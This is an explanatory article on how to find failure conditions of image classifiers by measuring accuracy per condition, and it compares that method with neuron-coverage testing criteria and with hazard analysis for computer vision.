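# Finding the conditions under which a classifier fails: performance evaluation combined with software-style testing

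## What a failure condition is, and why one accuracy figure does not reveal it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "not dog", or a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" or "no enlarged heart". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can tell from the code where they will fail. Developers usually summarise a classifier's performance with one number, its accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples outside the training data.

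A failure condition is a kind of input, describable in a few words, on which a classifier's accuracy is clearly below what the application requires. For a classifier that reads road signs, it might be rain at night. Researchers look for failure conditions by producing images that vary in chosen factors, such as weather, viewpoint and blur, and measuring accuracy separately for each combination. This method combines performance evaluation from machine learning with testing methods from software engineering.

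### Estimating accuracy and looking for faults

Performance evaluation treats accuracy as a quantity to estimate. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, define the correctness of a model $h$ as the probability that its answer matches the true label $c(x)$ when the input $x$ comes from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of future data:

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

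Nobody has the future data. Developers therefore set aside a test set, a sample of $m$ inputs $x_i$ with known labels $y_i$, and compute the share of correct answers on it:

$$\hat{E}(h) = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } h(x_i) = y_i}{m}$$

If the sample resembles the future data, the accuracy estimate is good. For a classifier that scores 97% on 10,000 randomly drawn test images, the 95% confidence interval extends about a third of a percentage point either way.

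Software testing can instead aim to discover defects. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, describes testing as running a program on a finite set of test cases, selected from a usually infinite range of possible inputs, and comparing its behaviour with the expected behaviour. A test case is an input together with the result the program should return. The tester can pick inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, and when the aim is to discover defects, a successful test is one that makes the program fail. The guide also distinguishes a fault, the cause inside the program, from a failure, the wrong behaviour a user observes. Because the cause of a failure is not always identifiable, it suggests speaking of failure-causing inputs instead of faults. This term suits neural networks, whose failures can seldom be traced to a faulty line of code.

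A test needs an oracle, which is the person or mechanism that decides whether each answer is correct. The specification can serve as the oracle for a sorting routine, but a photograph normally needs a person to look at it and label it, which is slow and costs money. Generated data makes this easier because a tester who prompts a generator for a picture of a dog already knows the correct label, assuming the picture does show a dog.

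Testers also differ in how much of the program they can see. The 2024 edition of SWEBOK's *Software Testing* distinguishes black-box techniques, which derive test cases from inputs and outputs alone, from white-box techniques, which use information about the program's design or code. For a neural network, white-box access means access to its architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. Measuring accuracy under a given condition needs only black-box access. Some methods of searching for failure conditions need more access, as do coverage measures that count how many of a network's neurons a test set activates.

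In ordinary software a single failed test case indicates a bug, but *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) notes that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily indicate a bug in a machine learning system, because developers validate these systems by statistical measures such as accuracy. A classifier with 97% accuracy will be wrong on about three images in a hundred, so showing its developers three misclassified images tells them nothing new. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), from an international body that certifies software testers, draws the same conclusion from the example of a cat that a model labels as a dog, and asks for test suites large enough to give statistically significant results. Testers therefore have to test a condition rather than a single image, using enough images of that condition to estimate an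 error rate.

Software engineers also evaluate performance, though under another name. In testing based on an operational profile, which SWEBOK also covers, the tester assigns each input its probability in actual use and infers the program's future reliability from the results. Standards bodies have begun to bring the two vocabularies together. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) sets out how the existing international standards for software testing apply to AI systems.

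### What a single test set misses

In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) list three shortcomings of evaluation on one test set. First, the usual indicators are global statistics, which are useful for ranking classifiers but don't identify the inputs on which each one performs badly. Second, it is difficult to cover all the good and bad operating conditions in one dataset. Third, shifts in the data and instability under small perturbations, both typical causes of degraded performance, are hard to detect with a single test set.

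Overall accuracy can hide a condition under which a classifier usually fails. Suppose a road-sign classifier answers 97% of 10,000 test images correctly, which leaves 300 errors. Only 100 of the images show rain at night, but the classifier gets 60 of those wrong, so 1% of the images account for a fifth of the errors. Accuracy on the other 9,900 images is about 97.6%, so the rainy-night images lower the overall figure by only a little over half a percentage point. Another classifier could also score 97% with its errors spread evenly, with three on rainy nights instead of 60, and the two would rank equally on a benchmark.

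The test set in the example contained rainy nights, but many datasets lack the condition that matters. Le Coz and colleagues remark that attempts to list every possible hazard for computer vision mostly revealed how complex the task is. If a condition occurs in one in 10,000 images on average, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example, and the one or two it may contain are too few to estimate an error rate. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, that real images typically come without any annotation of their conditions. The 100 rainy nights in the example can be found only if somebody recorded the weather and the hour.

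A shift in the data is a change, between testing and use, in how often each kind of input occurs. If the road-sign camera is used in a place where rainy nights make up 10% of what it records, its overall accuracy falls to about 91.8%, though the classifier is the same. A classifier can also fail because of a small perturbation, a change to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A test set normally contains only one version of each image, so it doesn't show how small a change would make each correct answer wrong.

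Measurements on trained classifiers support the arithmetic. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a dog classifier that had more than 99% accuracy on validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The tests used generated pictures, 50 for each condition. Accuracy was 0.98 for a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach by day, 0.94 when snow replaced the sun, and 0.86 when rain did. It was 0.66 for a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains. The result for blue dogs has little practical importance, and the picture generator may account for some of the lost accuracy. The drop from sun to rain on the same beach is harder to dismiss, though it amounts to six more errors in 50 pictures.

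Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a network for recognising enlarged hearts in X-rays. Its accuracy was 0.87 on 22,281 real test images. Splitting the test set by recorded facts such as sex, age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam gave accuracies between 0.80 and 0.94. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, based on image features and the network's own predictions, and accuracy across those groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Part of the spread reflects how common enlarged hearts were in each group (from 8% to 61%), but measures that do not depend on this also varied widely. In the worst group, the network classified almost every heart as enlarged, including healthy ones. However, that group differed from the others mainly in the network's high scores for "enlarged". Because those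 scores are the network's own output, a hospital could not use them to tell in advance which patients are at risk, so the algorithm had found a cluster of failures but not a condition that identifies them.

### Conditional risk and the definition of a failure condition

A factor is a property of the input that the tester varies, such as weather, and a level is one of its values, such as rain. A condition, written $z$, is a combination of levels, one for each factor. If the factors are weather and time of day, for example, (rain, night) is a condition. Papers also call a condition a "subgroup" or "subdomain".

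Metzen and colleagues define the risk of a classifier $f$ under a condition as its expected loss on inputs from that condition:

$$R_f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y \mid z)}\, L(f(\cdot \mid x), y)$$

The loss $L$ is a penalty for the classifier's output on image $x$ when the true label is $y$. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the risk is simply the error rate, and $1 - R_f(z)$ is the conditional accuracy, the share of correct answers within the condition. In practice the tester collects a number of inputs from the condition and averages their losses. For rain at night in the example, $R_f(z)$ is 0.60. The overall risk is the average of the conditional risks, each weighted by how often its condition occurs,

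$$R_f = \sum_z p(z)\, R_f(z),$$

and from this formula one can see why a single figure fails: any $R_f(z)$ can be as bad as it likes, provided that $p(z)$ is small.

The choice of loss matters when some errors are more serious than others. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 0.89 on one group, mostly men with a high body-mass index, which was better than its average for the whole test set. Yet it detected only about one in ten of the enlarged hearts in that group. Most of the group's hearts were normal, so a network that labels nearly all of them normal scores well. A loss that penalises a missed diagnosis more heavily than a false alarm would give the group a high risk.

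A classifier's risk can be high because the images themselves are ambiguous. With enough blur, a handwritten 3 and 8 look alike, and no classifier or person can do better than guess. Metzen and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline risk from the classifier's risk and rank conditions by the difference. The baseline is the loss that even a predictor that knew the true probability of each label, given the image and the condition, would incur. They cannot compute it directly, so they consider only conditions where the right answer is unambiguous and treat the baseline as zero.

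A failure condition is a condition, or a set of conditions described by few factors, in which accuracy is clearly below the required level even though the correct answer can be determined from the input. "Clearly" means that sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the required accuracy is 90%, 40 correct answers out of 100 are clearly below it, but 8 out of 10 are not, because a classifier with exactly 90% accuracy would get 8 or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

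The short description is just as necessary. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define a failure mode as any subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of the inputs and whose average score is below a target. This definition is too broad for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. The 300 misclassified images in the example form a subgroup with a 3% share and zero accuracy, so under a 1% minimum every classifier with 97% accuracy has a failure mode, and knowing that it has one adds nothing to the accuracy figure. The minimum share is also open to dispute. Metzen and colleagues hold that a safety-critical system must not have catastrophic but avoidable failures on any subgroup, however rare, and a 5% minimum would exclude rainy nights as a separate subgroup.

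Factors come in several kinds. An attribute describes the object or the scene, such as the viewpoint from which a camera sees a dog. A corruption degrades the signal, such as blur from a badly focused lens. A nuisance factor is anything that changes the input but should not change the correct label, such as the background behind a road sign. This last category overlaps with the others, because whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. Colour is a nuisance factor for a program that detects dogs, but it determines the correct label for one that reads traffic lights. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a factor is a nuisance, because the correct label must stay known while the factor varies.

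### The combined method

In 2022, Le Coz and colleagues proposed combining data-driven evaluation with testing to identify what causes performance to drop. Their approach measures performance on sets of generated data that sample various attributes, corruptions or nuisance factors. The inputs are chosen deliberately, as in testing, and the results are analyzed statistically, as in evaluation, so each condition gets a rate rather than an isolated example. Their experiment used the image generator StyleGAN2 and white-box access to a classifier of handwritten digits, but the general approach requires neither.

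1. Choose the factors and their levels. Together they should span the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system has to work. This takes someone who knows the application.
2. Generate labelled inputs in which the factors take the chosen levels. The generator may be a filter that adds blur, a 3D renderer, or a text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description.
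3. Choose which combinations to test. The number of conditions is the product of the numbers of levels, so it grows very fast: five factors with two to eight levels each gave the dog study 1,344 combinations.
4. Measure the conditional accuracy on each chosen condition, with enough inputs for a usable estimate.
5. Attribute the drop to a factor or a combination of factors. A score of 40% on rainy nights may come from the dark, from the rain, or only from the two together, and the tester needs dry nights and rainy days to tell which.
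6. Confirm the failure on real data, since a low score on synthetic images may reflect a defect of the generator.
7. Report each failure condition with its levels, its accuracy and the number of inputs behind the figure, along with the conditions that nobody tested.

The early steps need not run strictly one after another. Le Coz and colleagues in 2024 treated generation, measurement and selection as a loop, using the results so far to choose the next condition to try. This saves a great deal of computing time. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that tests chosen this way cannot estimate average performance, because they focus on difficult cases, and that passing a targeted set of tests does not certify a system as robust. The ordinary test set is therefore still needed to estimate how often the classifier will be right in use.

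## Coverage-based testing and how it differs

Software engineers also judge a set of tests by code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. For example, a postage program might add one surcharge for parcels over 20 kilograms and another for island addresses. Testing it with one heavy parcel sent to an island runs every line, which gives 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires each check to come out false at least once, so the tester adds a light parcel sent to a mainland address. Path coverage requires all four routes through the program, and each further independent check doubles the number of routes.

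A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs, so an unexecuted line is a definite gap in testing. The tester can usually work out from the line itself what input would reach it. Full coverage does not prove the program correct, since a line may work for the inputs tried and fail for others. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that testers still rely on coverage because they assume inputs that run the same code fail or succeed together. The main dispute about coverage-based testing of classifiers is whether a similar assumption holds inside a neural network.

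Counting the lines of code that tests run doesn't show how thoroughly they test a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and nearly all of it runs whatever the image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave ten randomly chosen inputs to each of 15 networks, and those ten always ran every line. They proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead.

### Neuron coverage

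A neuron is one of a network's small computing units. It takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and passes on a single number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test input:

$$NC(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the test set, $N$ the set of neurons and $\text{out}(n,x)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The formula does not use the correct labels, so coverage is the same whether the network's answers are right or wrong.

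The threshold has no natural value, and coverage depends heavily on it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images of handwritten digits through LeNet-1, a small network. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2 and 23.8% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger network that classifies colour photographs, coverage fell from 99% at 0.5 to 14% at 0.75.

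A toy example shows how little full coverage can mean. Suppose a network sorts road signs into red ones and blue ones. For each image it receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the redness $r$ and the blueness $b$ of the sign, and it has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, r-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-r)$$

The network answers "red" if $h_1$ is larger and "blue" if $h_2$ is larger.

| Image | $r$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Answer | Correct? |
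|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sign, clear day | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | red | yes |
| Blue sign, clear day | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | blue | yes |
| Red sign, fog | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 | blue | no |
| Faded blue sign, clear day | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | blue | yes |

The two bright signs activate both neurons, which gives full neuron coverage at every threshold from 0 up to 0.8, and the network classifies both signs correctly. A tester who stops at 100% coverage never tries fog, where a bluish haze makes the network misclassify the red sign as blue. Adding the foggy image would not raise coverage, so a tool that keeps only images that raise coverage would discard it.

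A finer measure would not solve the problem. The faded blue sign produces exactly the same activations as the foggy red one, but the network classifies only one of them correctly. Any criterion computed from activations alone must score the two images equally. In a real network, two images seldom produce the same activation in every neuron, but a misclassified image always resembles the wrong class at the output.

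### Finer criteria

Researchers have nevertheless put much work into finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers, the earliest from 2017. Two widely used refinements come from DeepGauge, a set of criteria published in 2018. Both start from each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$.

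For k-multisection coverage, the tester cuts the range between these two values into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S^n_i \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Boundary coverage concerns activations outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test drives above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test drives below $\text{low}_n$, then

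$$NBC(T) = \frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}$$

Usman and colleagues measured k-multisection coverage on LeNet-1 at 95% with 10 sections and 60% with 1,000. Boundary coverage was below 1%, which means that the test images produce much the same activations as the training images. This is normal for a test set drawn from the same source as the training set.

Suppose the training activations of both neurons in the toy network ranged from 0 to 0.8. With four sections per neuron, the foggy sign falls into sections that the bright signs have already covered. With 20 sections per neuron, the foggy sign and the faded blue sign each reach one new section out of 40.

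Surprise coverage, which dates from 2019, compares each test input with the training data. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations that $x$ produces in a chosen layer. In the version based on distance, $x_a$ is the training image closest to $x$ within the class that the network assigned to $x$, and $x_b$ is the training image closest to $x_a$ from any other class. The surprise of $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

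The tester picks an upper limit $u$, divides the range from 0 to $u$ into $k$ equal buckets $B_1$ to $B_k$, and computes the share of buckets that contain at least one test input:

$$SC(T) = \frac{|\{i : s(x) \in B_i \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k}$$

A test set thus scores well on surprise coverage if it ranges from familiar images to strange ones. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) compared this score with the ability of test sets to expose deliberately planted faults. Across 129 faulty copies of three image classifiers, they found a correlation of only 0.25. Their own measure, the average distance of the test images from the centre of their class, reached 0.87. It uses each image's true class, whereas surprise coverage uses the class that the network assigned, so a misclassified image can stand out in their measure because it lies far from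 the centre of its true class.

Neural Coverage, or NLC, does without thresholds, sections and buckets. Yuan and colleagues presented it in 2023 along with eight requirements that a criterion for neural networks should meet, among them that it should describe activations as continuous values and take account of correlations between neurons. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, let $\Sigma_l$ be the covariance matrix of the activations over the test set. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and its other entries record how pairs of neurons vary together. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries, divides by their number and sums over the layers:

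$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |(\Sigma_l)_{ij}|$$

The score rises as the activations spread more widely. Other criteria follow sequences of neurons through several layers, or adapt a rule for safety-critical software to check whether each neuron can independently change a neuron in the next layer.

### DeepXplore

The program that introduced neuron coverage, DeepXplore, was built to find failures without labelled data. It needs several networks that do the same job and an unlabelled image that all of them assign to the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random, and a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated, and then alters the pixels step by step to increase

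$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$ and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The search tries to change the answer of network $j$ while the others keep theirs, and to activate a new neuron along the way. Disagreement serves as the oracle: if two networks answer "car" and one answers "face", at least one of them is wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, the search does not notice it.

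Pei and colleagues restricted the alterations so that the images stayed plausible. DeepXplore could make the whole image lighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Lighting and dirt are factors in the sense used here, but DeepXplore looks for individual images that cause disagreement and does not measure how often a network fails at a given brightness.

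DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements among the 15 networks, which handled digits, photographs, driving scenes and two kinds of malware. Pei and colleagues also measured the neuron coverage of the standard MNIST test set on three digit classifiers. They rescaled each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 and counted a neuron as covered if its activation exceeded 0.75 for at least one image. The 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, which they took as a sign that standard test sets leave much of a network's logic untested. However, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on the same networks, excluding their fully connected layers, with nine starting images and in less than eight seconds, so full coverage is not evidence of thorough testing.

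Pei and colleagues also ran the search with and without the term for new neurons, three times each. Including it raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%. It also moved the altered images 7 to 30% further from the originals, which they count as a gain in diversity. Most of the disagreements therefore came from comparing the networks, not from pursuing coverage.

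### Whether coverage tracks faults or robustness

A coverage criterion is useful if raising coverage helps find more faults or build better networks. Most studies testing this have used adversarial examples as the faults, which are images with small perturbations computed from the network's weights to cause errors.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked each network by three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks. For each one they computed several coverage measures on the standard test images, along with robustness measures such as the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to an image must be before it can alter the network's answer.

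They measured correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER robustness score, $\tau$ ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the network with the higher coverage has the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs. The only positive correlation with robustness was weak and appeared on one of the two datasets. Networks whose coverage rose more with the adversarial examples did not gain more robustness from retraining.

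Dong and colleagues compared networks on a fixed test set, so their main result concerns whether high coverage is a sign of a robust network. A tester wants to know instead whether adding images that raise coverage is worth the effort. Yan and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with DeepHunter, a program that rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and reported that the quality of the retrained networks did not rise along with coverage. DeepHunter also exposed fewer failures than an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels increases the network's error fastest.

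Harel-Canada and colleagues, also in 2020, modified such a gradient attack to also activate more neurons. According to Yang and colleagues, the added goal made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) cite the same work for the broader finding that neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with defect detection, how natural the generated images looked, or how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

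The 2022 replication used four datasets, one of them satellite images, and added a larger network. Yang and colleagues altered training images with DeepHunter and kept those that the network misclassified. They then retrained networks either on the misclassified images that raised coverage or on those that did not. If failures that raise coverage are more useful for training, the first group of networks should have been better. The comparison gave p-values between 0.079 and 0.487 on eleven measures of quality, all above the usual limit of 0.05. Any advantage was therefore too small to establish, although the lowest values were not far from the limit and the result does not prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful. Gradient attacks again caused a higher rate of misclassification than DeepHunter, with a p-value below 0.001.

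The gradient attacks did not make DeepHunter's alterations redundant, though. After retraining on adversarial examples, networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). A developer who cares about blur or rotation therefore has to test with blurred and rotated images. This supports varying such factors deliberately, regardless of how neuron coverage changes.

Adversarial examples may be a poor stand-in for the errors that occur in ordinary use, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues worked with natural test images. They grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, which keeps a hundred near-identical errors from passing for a hundred discoveries. In experiments with four datasets and five networks, coverage did not correlate with the number of faults that a test set revealed. A measure of the variety of the images did better:

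$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{\top})$$

Each row of $V_S$ contains the features of one image in the set $S$, extracted by a separate, ready-made network. The determinant is the squared volume that the rows span, so a near-duplicate of an image already in the set adds almost nothing. Computing the determinant does not require running the classifier under test.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, studied programs that locate people in crowded scenes. They collected altered images on which a detector did much worse than on the originals, sometimes also requiring that the altered image raise coverage. Retraining on these images improved the detector's precision score by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the kind of robustness. They found no evidence that the coverage requirement contributed to the improvement.

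### Replies in favour of coverage

Xie and colleagues accept much of this criticism but blame the criteria in use, which have no clear connection to how a network reaches its decisions. They instead calculate how much each neuron contributed to a particular answer. The most important neurons in each layer form a "critical decision path", and suppressing the neurons on these paths changed 98.9% of the answers on average. Coverage depends on how far the paths of the test images differ from those of the training images.

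This measure distinguished between test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors, which earlier criteria had failed to do. It was also lower for test sets in which the network assigned most images to a few classes. The result is the best evidence here in favour of structural coverage, although it comes from the criterion's designers. A developer still cannot tell from a difference in score between two test sets which kind of image causes the errors.

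Even plain neuron coverage is sensitive to large gaps in a test set. In one digit classifier, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit shared about 74 of roughly 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared only 46. A test set without any sevens would therefore probably activate fewer neurons. A developer with labelled data, though, can find this gap by counting the images of each digit.

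In a more recent defence, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) severely criticise NLC. They argue that a coverage score must never fall when the tester adds a test. Code coverage satisfies this rule because a line that has run once stays covered, but NLC does not. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, and the variance is $(100+100)/2 = 100$. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to $(100+100+25+25)/4 = 62.5$.

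As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting a new input only if it raises the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 follow. If +10 and −10 come first, it is 100, and the tool ignores the other two. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times, the lowest and highest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by up to 10.42% on ImageNet. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from the score when testing is complete. The last layer alone accounted for more than 89% of the total.

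Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate coverage in general. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a good criterion should give a set of adversarial examples a higher score than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues distinguish coverage from fault-revealing power. A test set of only extreme cases may expose many failures while leaving most normal inputs untried, and it should then get a low coverage score. This argument weakens the negative studies somewhat, since a criterion can have value without predicting the number of failures. But it is only a partial defense of coverage, because Kim and colleagues also hold that the final purpose of a criterion is to make a test set good enough to catch most faults.

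They still defend coverage as a goal for testers, arguing that a finite list of regions to cover is easy for developers to understand and that the score cannot fall when the test set grows. They recommend realistic targets instead of 100%, a separate report for each layer, and evaluation against real or planted faults, including mistakes in the training code. Their defence would be stronger if developers could interpret the regions. A developer can often see from an uncovered line of code what input is missing, but cannot work out what photograph to take from the fact that neuron 1,204 never exceeded 0.75.

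### Coverage of a learned input space

A tester can also define the list of regions over the inputs instead of the neurons. Input Distribution Coverage (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from them. The tester divides the range of each number into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the test images reach. The counting follows t-way testing, in which every combination of levels of any $t$ factors must appear at least once.

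For example, eight numbers with ten intervals each give 28 pairs of numbers and 100 combinations of intervals per pair, or 2,800 combinations in all. Each image covers 28 of them, so covering all 2,800 takes at least 100 images. Manifold combination coverage applies the same principle. A manifold here is the small region that realistic images occupy within the space of all possible pixel arrangements.

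Input Distribution Coverage falls between structural coverage and testing by named conditions. The tester needs no access to the classifier's neurons and can keep using the same regions after the classifier is retrained. According to Kim and colleagues, it correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on neurons. It could also separate the two troublesome signs in the toy example, because an autoencoder that receives the whole picture can put a foggy scene and a clear one in different regions even when the classifier's activations are the same for both.

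However, an empty region is hard to describe in words, because one of the eight numbers might combine a digit's thickness with its slant. The autoencoder also learns only from its training images. If none of them shows fog, the learned space will probably have no region for fog, and a test set can reach full coverage without including any foggy images.

### Five points of comparison

| | Structural coverage | Coverage of a learned input space | Accuracy by condition |
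|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester counts | Neurons, activation ranges or paths that the tests reach | Combinations of intervals that the tests reach | Correct answers within each condition |
| Access to the classifier | Activations, sometimes also weights | None | Its answers |
| Labels | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, though a generator can supply them |
| What a result tells a developer | Which parts of the network the tests have not exercised | Which unnamed region has no test | Under which named condition the classifier fails, and how often |
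| When to stop | At a percentage that the tester chooses; NLC offers none | At a percentage that the tester chooses | When every chosen condition has enough inputs for a usable estimate |

Coverage, unlike accuracy, can be computed without labels, which helps when a tester has to choose which inputs to label. A company may have a million unlabelled photographs and only enough money to label a thousand. Guo and colleagues describe a branch of research that uses coverage to make this choice. Coverage or a measure of variety may be a sensible way to choose the thousand, though neither can replace the accuracy figures computed after labelling.

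Structural criteria are hard to apply without access to the network's internals. Only 12.7% of the criteria in the survey by Guo and colleagues work from inputs and outputs alone. Most of the others require the tester to read activations while the network runs. A customer who uses a classifier over the internet usually cannot do this, but can still measure conditional accuracy.

The two approaches differ most in what a developer can do with the result. A neuron coverage of 83.6% could rise or stay the same when foggy images are added, and neither outcome would show whether the classifier can read signs in fog. An accuracy of 40% on 100 foggy images shows that it often cannot. But a tester has to think of fog to run that test, and testing every condition on a list shows nothing about the factors the list omits.

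## Choosing the factors and generating the test data

Testers compile the list of factors from experts' knowledge of the application, a systematic hazard analysis, or the system's written requirements. They then need labelled images for each condition, and how much they can trust the labels depends on how they produce the images.

### Factors listed by experts

Experts can describe the operational design domain as a table of factors and levels. Metzen and colleagues used viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background as the factors for minivans, and age, gender, region, hair and background for pictures of people. Such a table is quick to write and easy to discuss with the system's future users. It also converts directly into prompts for a text-to-image model, because each condition fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence.

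Experts can easily leave out a factor. In their 2024 study of a dog classifier, Le Coz and colleagues varied weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint, but not the dog's breed, its size in the picture or objects in front of it. Their results cannot show whether those omissions mattered.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, reduces the risk of omissions by taking experts through a fixed set of questions. It is an established procedure in safety engineering, whose risk analysis methods began in the chemical industry. The experts divide a system into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each pair, they ask what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do.

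Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted the procedure to computer vision. They traced the path of information from the scene to the program's answer. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets one or more objects, and reaches the lens, the sensor and finally the program. The analysts described seven parts of this path by 52 properties, and 17 guide words made 884 pairs. After a year of work they had 947 entries, including these:

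| Part | Property | Guide word | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Single object | Texture | No | The surface looks uniform | The program finds no points to match |
| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | A mirror-like object is near the camera | The program takes the reflection for a real scene |
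| Several objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one with another |
| Sensor | Exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Details disappear in the dark |

One pair can lead to several entries. For example, in the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, more light sources than expected may overexpose the image or may remove shadows that a program relies on. The list has kept growing, and Zendel's thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), reports more than 1,000 entries.

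Testers first delete the entries that do not apply to their task. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. Six experts kept 289 of the 947 entries and searched three standard test sets for them. They found 76 in the best set, a collection of street scenes, so about three quarters of the relevant hazards were missing or overlooked. Effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were especially scarce.

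The experts also drew outlines around the hazards they found, and the researchers ran six stereo programs on the images. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole image. Boxes of similar size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up with five datasets and nine programs, again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. Both results support the experts' judgement about the hazards they listed, but neither can show that the list is complete.

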